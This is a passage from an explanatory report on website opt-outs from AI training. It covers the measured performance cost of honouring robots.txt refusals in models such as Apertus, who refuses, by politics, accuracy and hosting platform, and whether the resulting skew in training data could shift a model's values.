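| Cancels a paid account that allowed training | Lost | Lost |
| Cancels a paid account that refused training | Lost | No change |
| Leaves a free account that allowed training | No change | Lost |
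| Keeps the account but switches training off | No change | Lost |
| Only shares a boycott message | No change | No change |

The fourth row is a pure data strike, and the second is an ordinary consumer boycott. QuitGPT's total mixed several of these actions, and it is impossible to tell from an uninstall whether the person was paying or had allowed training. OpenAI could estimate the lost revenue from its accounts. The effect of the lost data would be harder to find because it would appear only in later models, which would also differ in many other ways. That effect would probably be tiny unless the people who left were unusual. If they were, their absence could also change the mix of people whose ratings train the model. Any concession by OpenAI would have been just as hard to attribute to QuitGPT, since the company also faced bad publicity and, according to Vincent, pressure from its own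 employees.

QuitGPT recommended several alternatives, including Claude, Gemini and smaller services that promised more privacy. Users who moved to one of these could help a competitor improve its models as well as its finances, much like the data contributions that Vincent and Hecht simulated in 2021. But a user who followed Vincent's advice and also refused training at the new company would give it a subscription but no training data.

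## 2025 and 2026: What models lose when opt-outs are honoured

By January 2025, robots.txt files barred AI crawlers from enough of the web for researchers to test what a developer loses by obeying them. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, compared small language models trained with and without text from websites that had opted out. They call the difference in test results the *data compliance gap*:

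```
data compliance gap = score with opted-out text − score without it
```

A positive gap means honouring opt-outs made the model worse. The gap varies with the test, the size of the model and how long the model trains.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The exact way to measure the effect of opt-outs is to train two models from scratch that differ only in whether their data includes the opted-out text. This is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also used a cheaper approximation. They took a model trained only on permitted text and finished its training in several versions, some with opted-out text added. This last stage is called the cooldown, because each step changes the model's weights less than the one before. The approximation resembles a developer buying a licence after most of the training is done.

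The researchers used FineWeb-Edu, which contains many pages from sites that have since barred crawlers, and applied the sites' January 2025 crawling rules to the whole dataset. They removed every document whose site barred all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and technology, or health.

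The mix of subjects and formats changed little overall, though the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose. None of the tests in this study measured a model's opinions, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that refusals also change the political mix of the remaining text.

The models trained from scratch had 1.5 billion weights, and each trained on 100 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is many times larger than that, so the model without opted-out text still trained on as much text as the other one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the mix of text, not of reducing the amount. If a developer had already used all the text it could find, honouring opt-outs would reduce the amount too, although diminishing returns suggest that losing a random 8% would hardly matter.

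### A tie on general knowledge

Fan and colleagues gave the models ten standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, next to what a model would score by guessing. The last column is for a third model, whose data also left out 1,158 news publishers.

| Test | Guessing | All text | Without opted-out sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
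| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA (how physical objects behave) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
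| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande (what an ambiguous word refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average, as published | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without Winogrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

On the published averages, the model that honoured opt-outs did slightly better, by 0.3 points. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. Without Winogrande, it falls 0.3 points behind. It lost on five tests, won on three and tied on two. (The published average for the third model also appears to be slightly wrong, since its ten scores average 42.75.)

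Differences this small are probably noise. Removing the news publishers raised the score on ARC-Challenge by 2.3 points, which is hard to explain as a real effect because the test covers school science. Each column describes a single model, and a second one trained on the same text would have scored slightly differently. The variation in the differences from test to test suggests that chance could easily move the average by half a point. The results are compatible with both no gap and a loss of about one point.

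Some of the tests could hardly have revealed a gap. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, all three models did little better than guessing, so worse training data had little room to lower their scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size learn fewer facts and give noisier results than larger ones. Their finding of a gap "close to 0%" is good evidence that a small model doesn't need the opted-out sites to learn basic language and common sense, but weaker evidence about knowledge that small models barely acquire.

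### Newspapers and their copies

Removing the 1,158 publishers from the third model's training data took out about another 4% of the tokens. The model did no worse on the ten tests, or on separate questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most. This is the more surprising result, because news publishers have been among the most eager to block AI crawlers.

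Fan and colleagues think copies explain this. They searched the dataset, before and after removing all the opted-out sites, for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three of those sites.

| Source of the matching passage | Share of documents, all text | Share of documents, without opted-out sites |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
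| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The *New York Times* match rate fell by only a quarter. The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles, such as a report about a quantum computing laboratory that appeared on somebody's personal site. That site hadn't blocked any crawlers, so the newspaper's robots.txt file had no effect on the copy. Medical Xpress itself often republishes material from elsewhere. One matching passage, about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, came from Stanford University's medical school and also appeared on another site.

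The match rates exaggerate how much remains, because one quoted paragraph is enough for a document to count as a match. The Stack Exchange rate is weak evidence that users' answers remain, since most of the matches were passages that a Stack Exchange user and another website had both quoted, including some lines from Poe's "The Raven". The researchers also did not test the explanation directly by removing the copies and training another model. Facts also spread without copying, since a blogger can report an election result in different words.

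So a newspaper that blocks crawlers withholds much less than the number of blocked articles suggests. It could pursue republishers, but it can do little about people who repeat the facts. Blocking withholds more when articles are new, because copies take time to appear and a model that finished training last month can't have been trained on this morning's news from any source. The experiments used old text, so they don't measure the value of new articles for retrieval.

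### Where a gap appeared

Fan and colleagues did find gaps in narrower kinds of knowledge. They tested the models trained from scratch on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions in several categories. The model trained without opted-out text did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims worded to mislead a language model. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims. Both explanations are guesses, and the second is hard to reconcile with how little the loss of news mattered elsewhere.

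To find out which opted-out sites mattered, the researchers used the cooldown method. From the 50 sites that had lost the most text, they picked out three groups: news, medicine, and mathematics and science. They then took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and finished its training with another 100 billion tokens. One version was trained only on permitted text, and each of the others was also trained on text from one group.

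| Text used in the cooldown | Reuters news | Facts that change over time | Medical research | Health and science claims | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted text only | 65.1 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| With opted-out news | 64.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
| With opted-out medicine | 65.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| With opted-out mathematics and science | 65.3 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

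Medical text raised the score on medical research by 1.6 points and the score on health and science claims by 2.4. The other two groups moved the medical research score by no more than 0.2 points, so the 1.6-point gain looks real, though small. News text raised one of the two relevant scores and lowered the other. The school science test mostly tests recall of facts, so it could not show whether the mathematics and science sites help a model reason.

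The groups were unequal in size, which may explain part of the result. The nine medical sites, among them WebMD, Healthline and the JAMA Network, held about 10 billion tokens. The ten news sites held about 1 billion, and the six mathematics and science sites 1.4 billion. Fan and colleagues added each group in proportion to its share of a 4.5-trillion-token dataset, so medical text made up around 0.2% of the cooldown and news about 0.02%. More news text might have had a larger effect.

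Even so, a tiny share of the text visibly improved the model in one field, much as the example of the organ builders suggests. Nine medical publishers could also coordinate far more easily than a thousand newspapers. But some of their text is available elsewhere, which weakens their bargaining position. BioMed Central, one of the nine, publishes its articles under open licences, and a developer can get them from a public archive. The gap on the Pinocchio questions also shrank when the model trained for longer. None of the tests covered expertise that only a few people have.

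A quiz about the *New York Times* shows why model size matters. Fan and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the newspaper's articles. The 1.5-billion-weight model trained on all the text got 28.9% right, and the one trained without opted-out text got 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%, and the 14-question difference between the models could be chance. A version trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text got 30.2%, so more training on other text may have made up for the missing articles.

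DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model that wrote the questions, answered 91.7% of them correctly without access to the articles. It may have reached some answers by eliminating implausible ones. But a model with that much knowledge could lose more than one that is nearly guessing, and the experiment can't show how much of that knowledge depends on text from publishers that now opt out.

### Apertus, a larger model that honours opt-outs

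Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre used the same approach in full-sized models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team ranked websites by how much text they supplied and looked up the robots.txt files of the top million in English and the top million in other languages. If a site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, the team deleted its text from every crawl back to 2013. They kept the text if they could not find a robots.txt file.

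Honouring opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The smaller loss outside English fits the Reuters Institute's finding that blocking varied widely between countries.

The table compares Apertus with OLMo 2, whose developers also publish their training data, and with models from Meta and Alibaba, which release the weights but not the data. Each score is an average over several tests. The last column covers the post-trained versions, which for the larger Llama means version 3.3.

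| Model | General language | Factual knowledge | Coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 74.6 |

The smaller Apertus beat Llama 3.1 8B on factual knowledge, partly because the tests cover dozens of languages, but the larger Apertus scored well below the larger Llama. Going from about 8 to 70 billion weights raised Llama's factual score by 13.5 points and Apertus's by only 2. One possible reason is that a large model can learn rarer facts, so it loses more when the pages containing them are missing. In that case, the gap would grow with model size, and Fan and colleagues' models were too small to show it.

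The Apertus team suspects a more mundane cause: they changed the larger model's weights too little at each training step. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubling the size of those steps gave better results when the team returned to the model in 2026. This makes the small steps the likelier explanation for at least part of the shortfall, but it doesn't rule out that missing text also hurt the model.

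The weakness in coding and mathematics probably has more to do with training methods. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that Apertus, unlike most of the competing models, had not gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes. The team did not relax its opt-out policy for version 1.5, but it added that stage and a mode in which the model reasons before answering. Switching this mode on raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

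People who work with Apertus still think the data rules hurt its performance. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, says leaving out data "has consequences on performance". Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for translation, described a slight gap in quality. A colleague of his estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. But the developers of those models also had more money and computing power, and Imanol Schlag, one of the Apertus project's leaders, told EPFL that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

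Measuring the gap for Apertus would take a second version trained with the opted-out data included and the team's other restrictions unchanged, which the team did not make. The team also removed the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages, used only permissively licensed code, and trained the model in a way that stops it from memorising long passages. A company could use the cooldown method to measure the gap for a frontier model at much lower cost than training the model twice.

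Honouring opt-outs in pretraining also doesn't keep out every trace of the refused text. The team shaped how Apertus answers controversial questions by having one of Alibaba's Qwen models score Apertus's replies. Outsiders don't know what Qwen trained on, but it may well have learned from sites that Apertus excluded.

### Stricter rules about permission

Apertus's developers used text unless its owner had opted out, but some developers have set a stricter standard. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduced two models, each with 7 billion weights, trained only on text in the public domain or under an open licence. They performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size with a similar training budget. Those Llama models were about two years old by then, but the comparison shows that a developer can build a usable model without taking text from people who never gave permission.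 This weakens any strike that relies on withholding ordinary text, at least against a developer satisfied with that level of ability.

*Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes a Polish and English model whose developers exclude any source that reserves its rights in robots.txt, in a page's tags or in its terms of service. If a source opts out later, they promise to remove its text from all future versions. Counting terms of service could exclude much more text, since Longpre and colleagues had estimated that terms of service restricted far more of C4 than robots.txt did.

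*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a filter that looks for signs of copyright in the text itself, such as an ISBN or a standard copyright notice. It found at least one sign in 23.74% of records. The amount removed depends on how cautious the developer is. A threshold of 0.3 on the filter's risk scale excludes 18.8% of the dataset, while only 1.65% of records score 0.5 or higher. Such a filter can catch a republished article that robots.txt misses, if the copyright notice was copied with it. It can also remove text whose owner would have been willing to share it.

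### Refusals since January 2025

Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, with training data from as late as April 2026. It still used the list of opt-outs from January 2025, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). If a site first blocked GPTBot in the summer of 2025 but kept allowing Common Crawl, its content could have been included in the new model's training data. Even a team that takes opt-outs seriously has to keep checking them, because they change over time, and the 8% loss is a figure for only one month.

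The list also covers only some of the web. For MINT-1T, a large public collection of images and text, Xu and colleagues found that excluding the sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files they had on record would have removed about 96%. They excluded only the known opt-outs, so most of the collection came from sites whose opt-out status they had not checked.

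Later measurements suggest that the loss has grown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put it at more than 20% in August 2025, although their figure covers only the older part of FineWeb-Edu and only Common Crawl's own crawler. A single company can also change the number of opt-outs quickly. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) traced about three quarters of the opt-outs on its lists of Czech and Slovak websites to one platform's default setting.

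Fan and colleagues suspect that their models held up because many smaller sites made up for the loss of the big publishers. If so, a web host that opts out on behalf of all its customers could do more damage than another newspaper opting out, because it would remove the small sites that developers have relied on.

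## 2025 and 2026: Who refuses and who stays

Some kinds of website refuse AI crawlers far more often than others, so refusals change a dataset's mix of sources as well as reducing its size. This change in the mix is *composition skew*. A model's opinions may or may not shift with it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti provide much of the evidence on who refuses. In September 2025 they fetched the robots.txt files of the million websites most visited in Google's Chrome browser, which account for 95% of the pages Chrome loads. They sorted the sites by subject, using the categories from Cloudflare's parental-control filters. Overall, 10.6% of the sites barred GPTBot completely. The rate was over 14% for entertainment and for news and politics, 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping.

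Startups, like shops, want customers to find them by any route. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the crawler rules of 569 young software and finance companies backed by the American investor Y Combinator. Only 18 (3.2%) barred a crawler that collects training data. Of the 98 companies that named GPTBot in their files, only 11 barred it, and most let it in. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers, and they warn that a crawler's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone weighed the decision. Still, marketing copy mostly stays available for training at a time when publishers are withholding more of their journalism.

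### News outlets by politics and accuracy

The differences within journalism are larger. Editors at the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rate news outlets for political leaning and accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from 3,668 of these outlets and found that 34.2% barred GPTBot.

| MBFC's rating of the outlet | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
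| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Every outlet has a political rating and a factual one. The two are probably correlated, since a site that prints conspiracy theories is unlikely to be rated politically neutral, so the table can't show which matters more. Right-leaning outlets may refuse less because of their politics, or because more of those on MBFC's list are rated poorly for accuracy.

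Some of the largest publishers don't fit the political pattern. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* covers the 50 biggest news sites and 11 AI crawlers. The *Daily Mail* and the *Telegraph*, both conservative British newspapers, barred all 11. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report barred none, but *The Independent* and *Politico* also barred none. The *Telegraph*'s head of search optimisation explained the blocking by saying that publishers get almost nothing in return from AI companies. A conservative newspaper that depends on subscriptions and advertising has the same reason to refuse as a liberal one, though an outlet that mainly wants its views to spread has less reason to.

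An early *WIRED* report, quoted in beSpacific's *Most Top News Sites Block AI Bots*, already showed this political gap. It found that over 88% of top-ranked US news outlets blocked AI crawlers, while right-wing outlets were far less likely to do so.

### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable websites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from MBFC. The reputable sites had high marks for accuracy and credibility and at most a moderate political leaning. The misinformation sites had low marks for both, and MBFC describes them as questionable, conspiracist or pseudoscientific. The researchers checked each site's file of crawler rules for restrictions on 63 AI crawlers. They fetched each file from seven places around the world in case sites treated visitors differently by region.

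Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file. Among all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%. These results agree closely with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's but don't independently confirm them, because both studies rely on the same editors' judgements and many of the same outlets.

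Older copies of the files in the Internet Archive show that the gap grew from about 18 percentage points to about 50 over 20 months, mostly in the first four. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites barred an AI crawler. Half of the reputable sites did so by January 2024. By May 2025, the rates were nearly 60% for reputable sites and 9.2% for misinformation sites.

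Popularity could explain part of this, since reputable sites tend to be more popular and popular sites refuse more often. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by comparing the popularity of the sites in each group that barred a crawler. The groups were similar among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but diverged below that, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone doesn't determine who refuses.

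The check is weak because it includes only 45 misinformation sites and doesn't compare refusal rates at each level of popularity. The researchers also examined 14 misinformation sites in the top 10,000 by hand and found that four of them (29%) limited AI crawlers, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. With so few sites, this could be chance, but it suggests that popularity matters too. An organisation's size and how it makes money might also matter, and the researchers plan to study both later.

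A crawler that gives its real name will also collect less from misinformation sites than their robots.txt files suggest. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage several times, changing only the name their program gave. When the name was ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request after answering it under another name. For Anthropic-AI, another name that many sites bar, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Nearly half of the reputable sites that refused both names also barred both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both did so. The others may use a security service that blocks bots, perhaps without the owner having thought about AI.

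### Websites by audience

MBFC rates news outlets by what they publish. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a measure from Robertson and colleagues that scores many other kinds of site by who shares them. Robertson and colleagues had linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations, and they scored each site from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). A score of −0.5 or +0.5 means that members of one party were about three times as likely to share the site as members of the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti called sites with more extreme scores than these hyperpartisan and the rest balanced.

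Among the 15,200 scored sites whose robots.txt files were collected, 18.5% of balanced sites barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of hyperpartisan sites on the left and 7.0% on the right. This difference is recent. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with skewed audiences barred Common Crawl's crawler.

"Hyperpartisan" is misleading for some of these sites. To find out what they write about, the researchers sampled five million sentences from each group and looked for pairs of words that appeared together unusually often. On the left, these included "climate" with "change" and "women" with "abortion", but also "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency, and "student" with "Yale". On the right, they included "pro" with "life", but also "Jesus" with "God". The hyperpartisan sites therefore seem to include universities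 and churches as well as campaigning outlets. A dataset with more text from these sites would reflect different views from one with more text from balanced sites, but it wouldn't necessarily contain more propaganda.

The word pairs also show that "transgender" appeared unusually often with "people" and "rights" on left-leaning sites, and with "children" and "school" on right-leaning sites. A model learns from words that occur together, so the mix of these sites in its training data could affect which associations it picks up.

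### What changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025. Outlets that MBFC rates highly for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. On the audience measure, the share from hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The two measures use different lists of sites and almost certainly different totals, so their percentages can't meaningfully be added together or compared with each other.

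The researchers also report other figures for partisan text that are hard to reconcile with these. In one passage, the left and right shares add up to 38.2% in 2020 and 47.2% in 2025. In another, hyperpartisan text grows by about half from before 2023 to after it, whereas a rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is an increase of only about an eighth. They do not say what total they used for each figure. All the figures show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

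Educational quality did not fall. The researchers took 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the program Hugging Face used to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of text scoring at least 3 out of 5 averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% from 2022 on. The later period includes more than a year and a half before GPTBot became public, so the comparison is only a rough test of what blocking did. An accurate news report of a council meeting would probably score badly on this scale, and a dataset could lose thousands of such reports without any drop in the average.

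### Whether blocking can explain the change

A short calculation shows how much skew the refusals could produce. Suppose a group of sites supplies a share *s* of a dataset and a fraction *r* of its text disappears, while a fraction *q* of everyone else's text disappears. The group's new share is:

```
new share = s(1 − r) / [ s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − q) ]
```

The share is skewed only if *r* and *q* differ, because equal values cancel out, however high they are.

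In 2020, hyperpartisan sites supplied 27.7% of tokens (*s*) and balanced sites supplied the other 72.3%. The refusal rate is about 7.15% for hyperpartisan sites (*r*), halfway between the rates on the left and the right, and 18.5% for balanced sites (*q*). Out of every 100 tokens, 25.7 from hyperpartisan sites and 58.9 from balanced ones would remain after the refusals. The hyperpartisan share would then be 25.7 out of 84.6, or 30.4%, which is close to the 31.0% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured.

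The match depends on assumptions that nobody has checked. The calculation assumes that sites that bar GPTBot also bar Common Crawl's crawler, which collects FineWeb's text, but the researchers say only that the results for the two crawlers were similar. The calculation also applies refusal rates from September 2025 to text that Common Crawl had collected by about June. The table shows that other assumptions matter more.

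| Assumption | Predicted hyperpartisan share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every site supplies the same amount of text, and no site barred crawlers in 2020 | 30.4% |
| As above, but sites already barred crawlers in 2020 at the rates found in 2022 | 30.5% |
| Sites that refuse had each supplied twice as much text as sites that don't | 32.6% |
| The 27.7% is a share of all FineWeb text, and the other 72.3% refuses at the 9.5% rate for Common Crawl's crawler among the top million sites | 28.2% |
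| Measured by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 31.0% |

Large sites refuse more often, so 32.6% could easily be closer to the truth than 30.4%. If so, blocking alone would have caused more skew than the researchers found, and something else must have offset it. In the last of these cases, blocking would account for only about a sixth of the increase. Because the result changes this much under reasonable changes to the assumptions, it can show that blocking is large enough to matter, but not that it caused the rise.

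The same formula gives a similar result for accurate news. If 55.4% of the text from highly rated outlets disappeared, along with 9.5% of everything else, those outlets' share of the text would fall from 0.46% to 0.23%, slightly below the measured 0.26%.

Other things also changed between 2020 and 2025. Common Crawl doesn't collect the same pages each time, and partisan sites may have published more while local newspapers closed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say they are not inferring causation. A stronger test would follow individual sites and check whether their text vanished soon after they changed their rules. Comparing 2020 with early 2023 would also show how much of the shift happened before most of the blocking.

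A developer that knows about the skew can partly correct it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how often each kind of source appears in training. By the figures above, leaving out a random 15% of the hyperpartisan text would bring its share back from 31.0% to 27.7%. This would restore the proportions, but the text would still come only from sites that hadn't refused. A neutral site that never edited its robots.txt file may be quite unlike a newspaper with lawyers and a licensing department.

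Licences also create differences between developers. Since some newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers and refuse everyone else's, OpenAI's training data may be less skewed than a competitor's, even if both obey every robots.txt file.

### One owner, many newspapers

A few decisions can account for hundreds of websites in a count, because one company may own many sites. In the data of Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, the three sites that ban the most crawlers, 54 each, are sister newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee. The researchers also found 26 reputable sites that had given Perplexity's crawler partial access and then barred it in July 2024, a month after reports that it was ignoring robots.txt. They see this as a sign that publishers keep up with news about AI, but a single company could also have changed the files for all 26 sites at once.

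Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cites a Nieman Lab count of 340 US local news sites that limit the archive's access. Many of them belong to five chains, including USA Today Co. and McClatchy. National publishers had already begun limiting access because they feared that AI companies would collect their articles from the archive's copies.

The high refusal rate among neutral outlets may therefore depend heavily on a few chains' decisions, and the political gap could change quickly. Deck's examples of sites that bar all unapproved bots include several right-leaning News Corp papers, such as Sydney's *Daily Telegraph*. If more conservative owners barred these bots, the share of right-leaning outlets that refuse might rise far above the 4.1% of September 2025, without any change in what editors or reporters think about AI.

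### Platforms that refuse for their customers

Outside the news business, the choice about AI often belongs to a company other than the site's publisher. Most owners of small websites rent them from a platform, such as a shop builder, that writes the robots.txt file for them. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center measured how often the platform also makes the choice about AI. Lawenda calls this delegated consent.

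In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from recent Common Crawl archives, and reached 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if, for example, it barred a named AI crawler or carried Cloudflare's line refusing AI training. Rules against all crawlers did not count, because they don't mention AI. The share of sites opting out ranged from 0.70% in German domains to 3.82% in Czech ones.

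Lawenda then compared each file with the standard files that platforms produce. A matching file counted as a vendor default if the platform opts out unless the owner objects, and as a vendor option if the owner has to switch the opt-out on. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The next table shows how much opting out depends on whether the owner has to act.

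| Platform or setting | What the owner has to do | Share of sites opting out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | Switch the opt-out off | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Hungarian shops | Switch the opt-out off | 67.0% |
| Shoptet, Slovak shops | Switch the opt-out off | 62.4% |
| Shoptet, Czech shops | Switch the opt-out off | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch the opt-out on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
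| Squarespace | Switch the opt-out on | 0.19% |

Shoptet, a company that hosts mostly Czech and Slovak online shops, uses a standard line that permits search and refuses training. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show that the line was added to 23 of them between early August and mid-September 2026, so it probably came with one update to Shoptet's software. Lawenda opened a trial shop in November and found the refusal already selected. Without this setting, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Statistically, platforms account for 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates and 84% of the difference between the Slovak and German rates, so national attitudes to AI or differences in copyright law can explain little of either.

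Settings that owners have to switch on are harder to interpret. Cloudflare (2025) introduced its managed robots.txt as an easy way to control AI training, but at most about one in fifty sites that use Cloudflare in these countries had switched it on. The other owners may not object to training, may not know about the setting, or may worry that refusing will hide their sites from AI search.

Common Crawl underrepresents sites that opt out, however, because a site that bars its crawler rarely gets into the archive. To measure the bias, Lawenda took 10,000 random domains from Slovakia's official register. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, so the list misses about a third of opt-outs. Vendor defaults accounted for 71% of opt-outs on the list but 30% in the random sample. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, though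 no similar register was available to check it.

In the random sample, 47% of opt-outs came from files that matched neither a platform's standard file nor any other site's file. Even these weren't all personal decisions, since 43% of the files of this kind that Lawenda examined on the main lists appeared to come from software.

### What a skew says about people's choices

For most of the web, delegated consent makes it unsafe to infer from composition skew that moderate publishers object to AI and partisan ones don't mind. A Czech shop may refuse training because its platform wrote the refusal, even if its owner has never heard of Common Crawl. A German shop whose platform writes no refusal stays open to training by default, though its owner might have refused if asked.

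Some owners change the setting. About 1% of Shoptet's shops carried a line that allowed everything, and more than a third of the Czech ones had no line. But Shoptet's setting can be left blank, so a missing line doesn't show that the owner considered the question. An owner who looked at the default and agreed with it would also leave the same file as one who never looked.

The objection is weaker for large news sites, where a company usually does decide whether to opt out and can explain why. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a widely used popularity list also opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites. The skew towards partisan and less accurate news may therefore come largely from real decisions, even if chain owners made many of them. But these are business decisions, and the reporters who wrote the articles may have had no part in them.

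Missing text has the same effect on a model whether its owner objected or a platform opted out by default, but platforms' defaults differ in whether they keep text out. Shoptet's line refuses training but lets crawlers fetch the pages, so Common Crawl can keep archiving Czech shops, and their text can still reach a dataset such as FineWeb unless somebody filters it out. Cloudflare's managed file bars Common Crawl's crawler by name, so the text never enters the archive. Shoptet's opt-out, the most common on the Czech web, may therefore affect the mix of training data less than Cloudflare's, which is much rarer.

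The cause of a skew matters to anyone who wants to reverse it or use it as pressure. A developer that wants access to the *Telegraph* again has to offer it something, while one software update could reopen thousands of Czech online shops to crawlers. Platforms that serve smaller languages have particular influence, because a single default can cover a noticeable part of all the Czech or Slovak text online. Lawenda suggests that platforms could ask new customers directly whether they want to opt out, which would produce fewer opt-outs than a default but better evidence that the owners meant them. Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains such a question since July 2025.

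## 2023 to 2026: Whether a skew in the data reaches a model's values

Refusals can change a chatbot's values only if four things happen in turn, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps. Some kinds of website must refuse more than others, and their refusals must change the mix of training text. The new mix must then change the *base model*, the model produced by pretraining, and that change must survive post-training.

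| Step | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of site refuse more often | Counts of robots.txt files on thousands of sites | Strong |
| Refusals change the mix of text | Dataset shares in 2020 and 2025, which moved in the expected direction | Moderate, since other causes are possible |
| A different mix changes the base model | Controlled experiments | Strong for large changes in the text, weak for changes as small as those refusals may have caused |
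| The change survives post-training | Controlled experiments on small models | Moderate, since post-training can weaken or reverse it |
| Refusals change the finished model's values | None | Untested |

Nobody has published a comparison of the values of two models that differ only in whether their training data included opted-out text, which would test the last row directly. Fan and colleagues trained such a pair but didn't test the models' opinions, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't train a version of Apertus that ignored opt-outs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti leave the effect on models' political neutrality to future research. Giving Fan and colleagues' two models a political questionnaire would be an easy start, though models that small tend to answer such questions inconsistently. For now, the evidence comes from experiments that changed the training text in other ways, usually by much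 more than refusals have.

### Partisan text in early language models

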